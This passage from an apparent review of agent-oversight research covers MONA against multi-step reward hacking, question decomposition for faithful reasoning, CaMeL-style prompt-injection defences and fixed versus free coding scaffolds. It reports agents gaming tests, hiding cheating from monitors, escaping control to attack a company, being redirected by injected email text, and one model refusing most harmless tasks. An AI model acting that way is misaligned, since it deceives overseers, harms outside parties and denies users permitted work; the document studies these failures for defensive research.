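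A reader of the blog post in which Farquhar, Lindner and Shah presented *MONA* objected that an agent trained this way might learn steps that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. One of the authors replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then see that the booking had not progressed and approve going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient, but not useless. The author would also let the overseer see each click's immediate effect, so in practice the ban covers only later consequences.

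The reply is convincing for mistakes that become visible at the next step, but weaker for mistakes that stay hidden and for hacks that fit inside one step. In some runs of the coding experiment, the MONA agent wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Only the penalty for length discouraged this. Developers can make steps smaller so that the overseer can judge them properly, but the overseer then has more steps to judge.

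### Move 37

MONA can produce an agent that is better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the overseer's chance of success if they took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always takes the action with the highest approval does at least as well as the overseer. For example, an overseer who always patches bugs at once might repair 60% of them. If they correctly judge that they would repair 80% if someone else reproduced the crash first, they will approve of reproducing it more than patching at once, and the agent will beat them by 20 percentage points.

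Such gains are limited to actions whose value the overseer can foresee. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. An overseer with those players' judgement would have given the move low approval, and MONA would have trained the agent not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA.

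In Go, giving up that move would have no benefit, because the reward for winning is exactly what the designers want. In most tasks the reward is less exact, so a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people often can't tell which. Using MONA means giving up both kinds of strategy.

None of the three experiments measures how much performance agents lose when they are trained on approval of each step. In each, the surprising strategy that ordinary training found was a hack, so an agent lost nothing of value by missing it. A fairer test would use a task with an exact score, where a surprising strategy could also be a good one. Researchers could train one Go program on wins and another on approval from players of known strength, and compare the results.

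An agent could recover some of these strategies by explaining them before the overseer decides. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it makes single-step hacking more likely, because training then rewards persuasive explanations. The solutions that fooled a small verifier in OpenAI's maths experiment illustrate this risk.

### The advice against using it

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm, so closer monitoring was the better option. One of them wrote in the comments under the blog post that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, let alone hacking over several steps. If so, MONA would have lowered the measured reward and prevented very little.

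The behavior of AI agents in 2026 has undermined much of this argument. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an evaluation in which a leading model tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of tasks. When developers block one way of cheating, agents often look for another. OpenAI also took over two months to notice that its models were misusing an internal system. The stakes have also risen. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the company's control during testing and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

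It is much less clear that MONA would have prevented any of this. Many of the cheats Rogero describes, such as looking up the answers to a test, are steps that a competent overseer would recognise as wrong. A monitor could catch those without a new training method. But if developers also train against the monitor, an ordinary agent can get more reward by hiding its cheating, as Baker and colleagues found at OpenAI. Under MONA, an agent gets no extra reward for hiding something now to benefit later. The method should therefore help most when each step looks reasonable and only the combination is harmful.

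MONA also can't guarantee good behaviour, because removing an incentive from training doesn't remove goals that a model already has. Farquhar and colleagues take this objection from *Arguments against myopic training*, an essay by Richard Ngo. A model might reason its way to a step that commits it to a later plan, even though training never rewarded that. In the grid experiment, MONA did correct an agent that initially always blocked the camera, but that agent was a small network with one bad habit, so the result is weak evidence about a language model that has many before this training starts.

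The performance cost for current agents is unknown. Farquhar and colleagues first tried more realistic tasks, but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. They expected this to have become easier by the time they published, but the core team had moved on to other projects. An extra experiment with agents bidding in auctions was inconclusive because the agents given ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers had expected.

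The advice now looks out of date as a general rule. The paper made an exception for cases in which a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that this exception now covers many more agents. But replacing ordinary training everywhere would reduce performance by an amount that nobody has measured. A developer could start with one such case and train two copies of a current agent on the same step rewards, giving only one of them credit for later steps. Scoring both on tests that neither could have influenced would give the first realistic estimate of how much MONA reduces performance.

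## Isolated steps and plans fixed in advance

Developers can also make an agent's work easier to audit by limiting the information each part of the system receives. If a model answers a question without knowing what the answer is for, the purpose can't have influenced the answer. If a model plans a task before the system reads the user's emails, nothing in the emails can change the plan. A reviewer can then rule out these influences without trusting the model's account of its reasoning. The drawback is that the model sometimes needs the information that was withheld.

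### One question answered in pieces

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested the first kind of limit at Anthropic. Their method, factored decomposition, splits a question into simpler ones and has the model answer each without seeing the rest. One of their examples asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore:

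1. The model reads the question and writes two subquestions, asking when each band formed.
2. Each subquestion goes into its own context, which is a fresh prompt without the original question. The model answers 1996 in one and 2004 in the other.
3. The model reads both answers and decides whether it needs to ask anything else. If a later subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer before asking it.
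4. A final prompt combines the original question with the subquestions and their answers, and the model answers yes.

This takes at least five calls to the model, while ordinary chain of thought takes two (one to reason and one to answer).

The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate version in which the model wrote subquestions and answers in one continuous text. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now very old.

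| Method | Accuracy | Reliance on full reasoning | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy change when nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Decomposition in one context | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Decomposition in isolated contexts | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

The last three columns measure faithfulness. For the first, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. A higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach that answer. For the second, they planted a mistake in one step, had the model continue from it, and counted how often the final answer changed. For the third, they nudged the model towards a particular answer, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong one. The model didn't mention these suggestions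 in its reasoning, so a reader couldn't see what caused any drop in accuracy.

The 4.2-point drop in accuracy from ordinary chain of thought to isolated contexts is probably not due to chance, since the margin of error is about 3 points. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning, so isolating the contexts eliminated two-thirds of the benefit of chain of thought.

The intermediate version helps separate the effect of isolation from that of the question-and-answer format. The format alone barely reduced accuracy and made the model much more sensitive to planted mistakes, but it did not protect against nudges. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary chain of thought, 29.1 with decomposition in one context and 9.2 with isolated contexts. Isolation helps because the model answers the subquestion about when Paramore formed without seeing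 the user's opinion. The model still sees that opinion when it writes the subquestions and combines the answers, which probably explains the remaining 9.2-point drop.

Isolation reduces accuracy for the same reason. Each subquestion has to contain everything needed to answer it, and the model sometimes left something out. It might then repeat the unanswerable question instead of correcting it.

When a model relies more on its written steps, a reviewer can learn more from them about where the answer came from, but genuine mistakes in the steps probably do more damage. If the model had dated Paramore to 1994, the final step would probably have repeated the error, whereas a model that relied less on its written reasoning might still have answered correctly.

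### Would current reasoning models lose accuracy too?

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Some evidence suggests that faithful reasoning and accuracy don't conflict in general. *RFEval* (2026) tested whether models' answers followed from reasoning that researchers had altered to support a wrong answer. After controlling for model and task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09 (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers, although models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers.

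These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if a developer made one model more faithful by hiding context from it. They fit the explanation that the 2023 model lost accuracy because it was missing context, not because faithful reasoning is inherently less accurate.

According to the studies that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews, reasoning models are more faithful than other models but still far from perfect, and those trained by reinforcement learning acknowledge relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing steps from Grok-4's reasoning hardly changes its answers, a test similar to the first faithfulness measure above. This result may overstate how unfaithful the reasoning is, because a model that reaches an answer by three independent routes can lose a step from one and still have the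 other two.

The loss in accuracy today could be smaller or larger than 4.2 points. Newer models are probably better at writing subquestions that make sense on their own, which would reduce the loss. But their ordinary reasoning has also improved, so breaking it into isolated steps could lower accuracy more.

### A plan written before the data arrives

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which hides information from the planner to stop text in emails, files and web pages from redirecting an agent. CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one model plans and another reads.

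Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with an office task. The user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
message = get_last_email()
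address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

The first line fetches the email and stores it under a name. The second passes it to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an address. The third sends the reminder. A separate program, the interpreter, runs these lines and records where each value came from. The address came from an email, so if it isn't on a trusted list, the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything.

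CaMeL is therefore a kind of fixed workflow, with a new one written by a model for each task. A reviewer can read the whole plan before it runs and see that the agent will only send one message. The address could still be wrong, because the reading model can make mistakes.

### How many tasks it loses

Early results showed a large loss in performance. GPT-4o with CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, according to the published result listed in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's own tests, GPT-4o completed 83.0% without CaMeL. The 29.4-point gap is approximate because the two figures come from different teams.

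CaMeL's developers also report that, on the median task, it used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an ordinary agent. With equal token budgets, the performance loss would therefore probably be more than 29 points.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) has the most recent measurements. It used 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced success by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The reduction averaged 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and about 27 points for the other three. A stricter version, which also stops agents from mixing the data they collect into the instructions they give each other, reduced success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

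Stronger models seem to lose less performance because they write better plans. The trend was similar but less regular on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, where the results are harder to interpret because Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks.

CaMeL's planner also has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the output format to every tool, which they count as one-time work for each set of tools.

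### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Most of the failures in that experiment happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes only a tool's output revealed that the task needed another step, and the plan didn't include it. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period. The rest of the program then used that data as if the user had asked for it.

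Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a precise definition of the tasks that should be safe from this problem. A task is data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a final response solves it whatever the data turn out to be. Otherwise it is data-dependent. They illustrate the difference with three requests:

- Forward the top three emails to a colleague. The steps are the same whatever the emails contain.
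- Summarise the top three emails and send the summary. The steps are still the same, as long as a separate model can read the emails and write the summary.
- Check the top three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The right steps now depend on what the emails contain.

The resulting loss can be written as a formula. Let x be the data, a a sequence of steps, and p(a, x) the chance that those steps succeed with those data. Then

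loss from not looking = average over x of [best p(a, x)] − best over a of [average p(a, x)]

An agent that looks at x can choose the best steps for it, while one that doesn't must use the same sequence for every x. Suppose half of all mailboxes contain a meeting request and every step works perfectly. An agent that reads the emails first always succeeds. An agent that fixes its plan in advance succeeds half the time, whether or not the plan adds a meeting, so the loss is 50 points. For the first two requests, the same sequence is best whatever the emails contain, so the loss is zero.

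Hiding x therefore lowers the best achievable score. Factored decomposition can lower it in the same way, where x is the original question.

CaMeL's programs can contain branches, so the planner can write "if the reader finds a meeting request, add it to the calendar" and recover all 50 points. If a to-do list has ten items and each needs one of five actions, a loop with five branches covers all of the nearly 10 million possible sequences. But the planner has to include all five actions in advance, because the program can't add one while it runs. Bug repair is particularly hard to plan this way, because each file an agent reads may change which file it should open next.

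An agent can write its plan as a program without performing worse. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared robot agents that wrote programs with agents that called tools directly, using GPT-6 Astra. The agents that wrote programs had a 14% higher success rate and used 65% fewer tokens. But they received selected feedback as they worked, which CaMeL's planner does not.

A simpler robot experiment in *AEROS* (2026) shows the benefit of feedback. A robot that planned once succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, while one that replanned after every step succeeded in all 100. Replanning added 0.7 steps on average and used the planner five times instead of once. But the researchers had set an alignment operation to fail 30% of the time, so the fixed plan's 70% largely reflects that setting. A fixed plan with one retry would have succeeded about 91% of the time if the two attempts failed independently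 (1 − 0.3 × 0.3).

### Plans with more branches

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, took branching much further. They worked with agents that operate ordinary desktop software by clicking and typing. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action, but under CaMeL the planner never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might be there. In their method, NOVA, the planner writes each step in three parts: the program gets a description of the screen from the reading model, checks it against what the planner expected (such as a login page), and then acts or switches to a fallback.

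The extra branches helped the agent complete far more tasks. With a basic version of CaMeL, it succeeded within three attempts on 18.3% of 60 tasks, and NOVA raised this to 58.3%. The average plan grew from 72 lines and 11 branches to 213 lines and 40 branches.

Longer plans are also harder to audit. The three-line program for Bob's reminder takes a few seconds to read, but a reviewer approving one of NOVA's plans has to consider about 40 branches, and roughly half of the plan's steps never run. The reviewer therefore does extra work in place of some of the lost performance.

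Foerster and colleagues report that NOVA retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but this comparison allows the restricted agent more attempts than the unrestricted one. Within five attempts, NOVA solved 62 of the 109 tasks that an unrestricted agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. On the first attempt, it solved 28.4% of them.

Foerster and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 19% for small models, but this figure compares three attempts by the restricted agent with one by the unrestricted agent. On the first attempt, the restricted version of a 7-billion-parameter agent solved 51 of 339 tasks, compared with 60 for the unrestricted version, a drop of 2.7 percentage points. The restricted agent had an advantage even in this comparison, because its plans came from a separate and more capable model. They found that the choice of planner mattered far more than the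 choice of model operating the screen.

NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unrestricted agent. The researchers also combined it with Fides, a Microsoft system developed by Costa and colleagues. Fides plans one step at a time but hides untrusted text from the planner. It solved a similar share of the 60 tasks within five attempts (66.7%, compared with 65.0%), but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unrestricted agent because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

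### Letting the planner see a little

Planning step by step is more practical on office tasks, where there is much less to read than on a screen. Fides can handle the meeting request by having the reading model answer only yes or no. The planner uses that answer to decide what to do next, while the emails stay hidden. If the planner needs more, it can open the text, but it then needs approval for certain actions. Costa and colleagues found that, with those permission checks switched off, hiding the text reduced task success by only 6.3% compared with a basic agent.

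Prudentia, a later version from Microsoft (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*), also gives the planner the rule for each tool in the tool's description, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. Before the planner opens any hidden text, it has to write down why it needs the text and which tools it will use afterwards. It can also ask the user to vouch for a text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

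Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made restricted agents look worse than they were. Those studies counted a task as failed if the restricted agent needed a person's approval, but allowed the ordinary agent to act freely. In practice, companies often require approval for an ordinary agent's important actions too. The researchers therefore measured success both with and without approvals. These are their results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo:

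| Agent | Success without approvals | Success with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every important action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia did as well without any approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. When both could ask for approval, Prudentia was 7.7 points ahead. With GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before acting, Prudentia's success rate with unlimited approvals was 61.4%, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary agent. As in Starace's planning experiment, the extra structure helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one.

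The improvement requires more computation. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost between 3.9 and 6.3 cents per task, about 4 to 10 times as much as an agent with the same permission checks but no hidden text. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost. A few cents is little compared with the value of the time a person spends on an approval, so the extra computation may still save money overall.

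Fewer approvals also mean that people check less of the work. A user who vouches for an email containing ten jobs has judged it trustworthy but hasn't looked at the ten actions that follow. That may be enough to protect against outside interference, but it doesn't help catch mistakes such as the agent misunderstanding the fourth job. The researchers acknowledge this by limiting their claims to security.

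### Checking a plan before it runs

A program can do some of this checking if the plan exists in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) tests each CaMeL plan against rules about the order of events, such as requiring the agent to get confirmation before a high-impact action. If the plan could break a rule, the planner must repair and resubmit it. This could make NOVA's 40 branches manageable, since the reviewer would only have to read the rules. But the check covers only what is in the rules, and it can't show whether the plan will accomplish the task.

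Better planning languages could also recover some of the lost tasks. CaMeL's planner can't define its own functions, because the interpreter has to trace every value. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) removes this limit by using a language whose compiler checks what each piece of code can access. The planner can then write more kinds of plans, but it still has to write them before it sees the data.

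Systems that plan as they go, such as Fides and Prudentia, can check each action as it comes up, but a reviewer can't check the whole plan at the start. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, found no study that could guarantee in advance that a plan assembled this way would be safe. It suggests verifying common plan templates beforehand and letting the agent fill in only the details. An office agent might have one template for scheduling meetings and another for sending reminders, and would need a person's help when neither fitted.

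## Fixed pipelines and free agents on coding and research tasks

In 2024, Agentless, a system that follows a fixed sequence of steps, repaired more bugs than any free agent with published code. It locates the fault, writes patches and validates them, always in that order. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Agentless* that the models of the time were bad at choosing their own steps. A free agent could spend 30 or 40 turns on one bug, misuse its tools and build on an early mistake, and a developer who read the record afterwards would struggle to find the turn where it went wrong.

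### One bug through the pipeline

One of their examples comes from SQLFluff, a program that checks the style of database queries. It advises programmers to write COALESCE instead of either of two similar functions, IFNULL and NVL, and the repair should make each warning name the function that the programmer actually used. Agentless handles a bug like this in five stages:

1. The model reads the bug report and a list of the project's file names, and picks the files most likely to need changes. A text-similarity search adds candidates, and the top three files go forward.
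2. The model sees an outline of those files, picks the relevant classes and functions, reads their code and chooses where to edit. It makes the last choice four times, which gives four sets of locations.
3. For each set, the model writes ten patches, so there are 40 in all.
4. The model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. Agentless runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. The SQLFluff test submits a query with both functions and expects two warnings, one naming each.
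5. Agentless runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then drops those that fail the new test, unless all of them fail. Patches that amount to the same code count as votes for it, and the code with the most votes wins.

With GPT-4o, Agentless repaired 96 of the 300 bugs in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, or 32.0%, at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent, a free agent using the same model, repaired 18.3% at $2.53 and used over six times as many tokens. The best free agent with published code, AutoCodeRover-v2, repaired only four fewer bugs than Agentless. Several commercial systems scored higher, up to 43.0%, but their makers did not release the code.

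Xia and colleagues took the other systems' scores from the public leaderboard or from published reports, so the budgets were not equal. One agent, Moatless, repaired 24.7% of the bugs at $0.14 each. Five Moatless attempts at each bug would have cost the same as one Agentless repair, and might have closed some of the gap.

A drawback of the fixed order is that the pipeline never returns to an earlier stage. When the model chose files by name alone, it included the right ones for 78.7% of the bugs. The text search is meant to recover some of the rest, but if the right file is not among the top three, the later stages work on the wrong code. A free agent could notice that nothing fits and look elsewhere.

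In return, every repair leaves the same kind of record, and a reviewer can check each stage separately. The record can be unreliable, though. Agentless produced a test that reproduced the bug in 213 of the 300 cases, but when Xia and colleagues applied the developers' own fix, only 94 of those tests showed the bug as resolved. A reviewer would therefore have learned little from seeing a patch fail its reproduction test, because more than half of the tests would also have failed a correct patch.

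### Tighter control with the tests supplied

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala et al., 2025) compared fixed and free systems more directly, with GPT-4.1 in all of them. It also gave every system the human-written tests that the repair had to pass, which SWE-bench normally hides.

TDFlow fixes the order of work but leaves the model some freedom within each stage. One sub-agent reads the code and proposes a patch, but it can't edit files or use a command line. The workflow then runs the tests. For each failing test, a separate sub-agent investigates with a debugger and writes a report, and the first sub-agent uses the reports to propose a new patch.

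| System | Who sets the order of steps | Bugs repaired | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDFlow | Developers | 88.8% | $1.51 |
| Agentless | Developers | 61.0% | $0.53 |
| SWE-agent | Model | 49.0% | $0.89 |
| OpenHands | Model | 47.8% | $1.32 |

TDFlow's larger budget can't explain its lead over SWE-agent. For the same money, SWE-agent could have made about 1.7 attempts per bug. Even two fully independent attempts, with the tests used to identify any success, would have raised its success rate from 49% to only 74%.

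The comparison still favours TDFlow in another way, because Han and colleagues designed it for exactly this task, whereas the free agents were built to work from a bug report and received the tests through a modified prompt. TDFlow also depends heavily on having good tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people had checked for solvability, it repaired 94.3% with GPT-5 and human-written tests, but fewer than 70% when it had to write its own tests.

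In Han and colleagues' study, three engineers read all 800 runs with human-written tests and found 7 in which TDFlow had gamed the tests. The restrictions may help explain this low rate, since a sub-agent that cannot edit files has few ways to cheat. But the study reports no comparable count for the free agents, so we can't tell how much the restrictions contributed.

### Smaller differences with stronger models

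Many developers now believe that stronger models need less structure. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a June 2026 survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues, includes public results that seem to support this. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points.

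Both ranges mix model versions. The 33.6% entry is dated to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original release in June 2024, but according to the survey's notes, the other entries whose version is known used an update from that October. Without the June entry, the first range is 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points, and almost all of the apparent narrowing disappears. In the second range, the 73.2% score is for Opus 4 and the two higher scores are for Opus 4.5.

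The survey does contain a better comparison. Mini-SWE-agent is a scaffold of about 100 lines of code that leaves nearly everything to the model. Setting it against the best of the more elaborate open scaffolds, one model at a time, gives this:

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Best elaborate open scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points |
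| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 points |

The benefit of an elaborate scaffold shrinks steadily as the models improve. The last difference is probably understated, because mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% with extended reasoning. With medium reasoning it scored 74.4%, which would widen the difference to 3.2 points. These are also public results from different teams, not a controlled experiment.

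But the elaborate scaffolds in this table are free agents too, because they give the model more tools and still let it decide what to do next. The table is therefore evidence that stronger models need fewer tools, not that they do better without a fixed order.

There is much less evidence on fixed order. With GPT-4o, the fixed pipeline Agentless scored 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the free agent SWE-agent scored 23.2%. With the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless scored 50.8% and another structured workflow, PatchPilot, scored 53.6%, while two free agents scored 49.0% and 53.0%. The advantage had mostly disappeared. We would expect this if the pipeline had mainly been correcting bad searches, since a model that searches well leaves less to correct. The survey lists no fixed pipeline for any later Claude model, so we can't use it to check whether the same holds for them.

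Some of the structure may also have moved into training. *Kimi-Dev* trained a model on the separate steps of an Agentless-style pipeline, such as locating a fault and editing code. The model reached 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a workflow at the time. The paper then used the same model as the starting point for a free agent, on the theory that it had already learned the skills the pipeline's steps require. A model trained this way might need less structure at run time because it already learned from that structure in training.

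In Starace's planning experiment and in tests of Microsoft's Prudentia, however, the added structure helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one. A stronger model may need a procedure less but be better at working within one.

### A controlled test of three scaffolds

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on the same 642 software tasks with the same time limit. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing. I calculated the spread on the 51 hardest tasks from their counts.

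| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread, all tasks | Spread, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points | 7.8 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points | 21.6 points |

Across all runs, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a task was solved. The task explained 32%, and most of the rest was variation from run to run.

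The small spreads for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 partly reflect how easy the benchmark has become. A model that solves 97% of the tasks has only 3 points left to gain from a better scaffold. The spreads are wider on the hard tasks, which leave more room for improvement, although with 51 tasks a difference of four solutions could easily be chance. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, depended most on its scaffold in both columns.

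Scaffolds had a larger effect on computation. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-SWE-agent, the simplest scaffold, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million under all three scaffolds.

A small spread in scores between scaffolds helps oversight whether or not the claim about structure is correct, because a developer can pick the scaffold that is easiest to audit and lose very little performance. However, this applies only to scaffolds that someone has tested, and none of these three imposes an order of steps.

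Dan and colleagues found that, for all three models, testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving the task, even after they controlled for scaffold, programming language and length of run. A fixed order of steps could enforce this habit. But agents may test more when a repair is already going well, so requiring the test might help less than the association suggests.

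### Tasks where the scaffold still matters

Scaffolds make a larger difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results under at least three scaffolds, and the median spread in a model's scores was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 76.4%, depending on the scaffold. Part of that difference comes from computation. The scaffold with the top score gave the model a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt, while one that scored 62.9% gave it 79,400.

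In the CORE-Bench study, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, two models would have solved all 39 tasks if the best scaffold had been chosen for each task, but this could be because each additional scaffold gave the model another attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1%, 82.1% and 89.7% under its three scaffolds. If its failures had been independent, at least one scaffold would have succeeded on 99.7% of the tasks. Choosing the best scaffold for each task also requires knowing the results in advance.

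The differences between individual models are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks under a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 94.9% under OpenAI's Codex CLI, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task under CORE-Agent. A developer who measured how much a procedure reduces one model's performance could therefore badly misjudge its effect on another.

Judging from the logs, a likely reason is that agents fixed the original code 82% of the time under Codex CLI but only 49% of the time under CORE-Agent, although these rates cover different sets of models. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed the original code succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for agents that abandoned the code and wrote their own. Agents probably also rewrite the code more often when a task is hard, but the gap in success was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

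### Rules that widened the search

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* tested how binding a scaffold should be. An agent had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. It trained the model on its choice, saw the scores and tried again, for ten rounds. The model scored 28.8 with no further training and 37.1 when trained on the whole pool. Claude Code worked under five sets of instructions:

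| Instructions | Mean score | Best session | Rounds based on evidence | Rounds trying a new kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 57% | 27% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 51% | 43% |
| Optional summaries of papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 70% | 38% |
| Must write down evidence and a hypothesis first | 32.9 | 33.3 | 91% | 34% |
| Must adapt a published method | 34.0 | 34.9 | 100% | 67% |

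Optional advice made little difference to the scores. The agent mentioned more sophisticated ideas but usually went back to adjusting the proportions in its previous choice.

The two binding protocols had opposite effects. Requiring the agent to adapt a published method produced the best session of all, and the agent tried new kinds of method more than twice as often. Contrary to the usual worry, a procedure can evidently lead an agent to strategies it would have missed on its own. However, the mean rose by only 0.3 points, and the sessions varied too much for this increase to be reliable.

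Requiring written evidence and a hypothesis before each round is closer to what an auditor would want, and it lowered the mean from 33.7 to 32.9. This drop is about a sixth of the improvement the agent achieved without the rule, and it is one of the few figures in this area that come close to directly measuring how much legibility reduces performance. But the protocol also required the agent to make the smallest change that would test its hypothesis, which may have reduced performance more than the writing did. Testing the protocol without that requirement would separate the two effects.

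Smaller ablations also suggest that the details of a procedure matter more than the amount of it. *TSFLab* (2026) removed parts of a workbench for forecasting research, one at a time. Completion fell most without the written guide, because agents then wrote their own code for loading data. Every rejected attempt had split one dataset into training and test data at the wrong point. A forecast tested on the wrong data still gets an ordinary-looking score, so someone reading only the results could easily miss the mistake. In *ReCreate*, adding one check raised the pass rate of software agents by over 2%. The agents had been committing their changes too early and so submitted an empty patch.

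*ChromaFlow* (2026) reports the opposite. Extra planning, retries and searching looked promising on 20 tasks, but on the full set they increased cost without improving the answers. *DeltaSelect* (2026) describes a coding workflow whose score fell from 35.9% to about 30% when its developers reduced plan review to save money. Another version of that workflow scored 23.2% and then 27.5% with no changes, so the drop of about 6 points is only slightly larger than the difference between two identical runs.

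### What the scores leave out

Most of these studies compare simple scaffolds with elaborate ones, and simplicity is easy to confuse with freedom. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) chose mini-SWE-agent for a programming tournament because it makes few assumptions about how a model should work. On each turn the model writes a thought and one command, then reads the output, which is about as simple and as free as a scaffold can be. Agentless is also simple, but it fixes the order of steps. OpenHands is elaborate and free, while TDFlow is elaborate and mostly fixed. Comparing mini-SWE-agent with OpenHands therefore can't measure how much a fixed order lowers performance, because both let the model choose the order.

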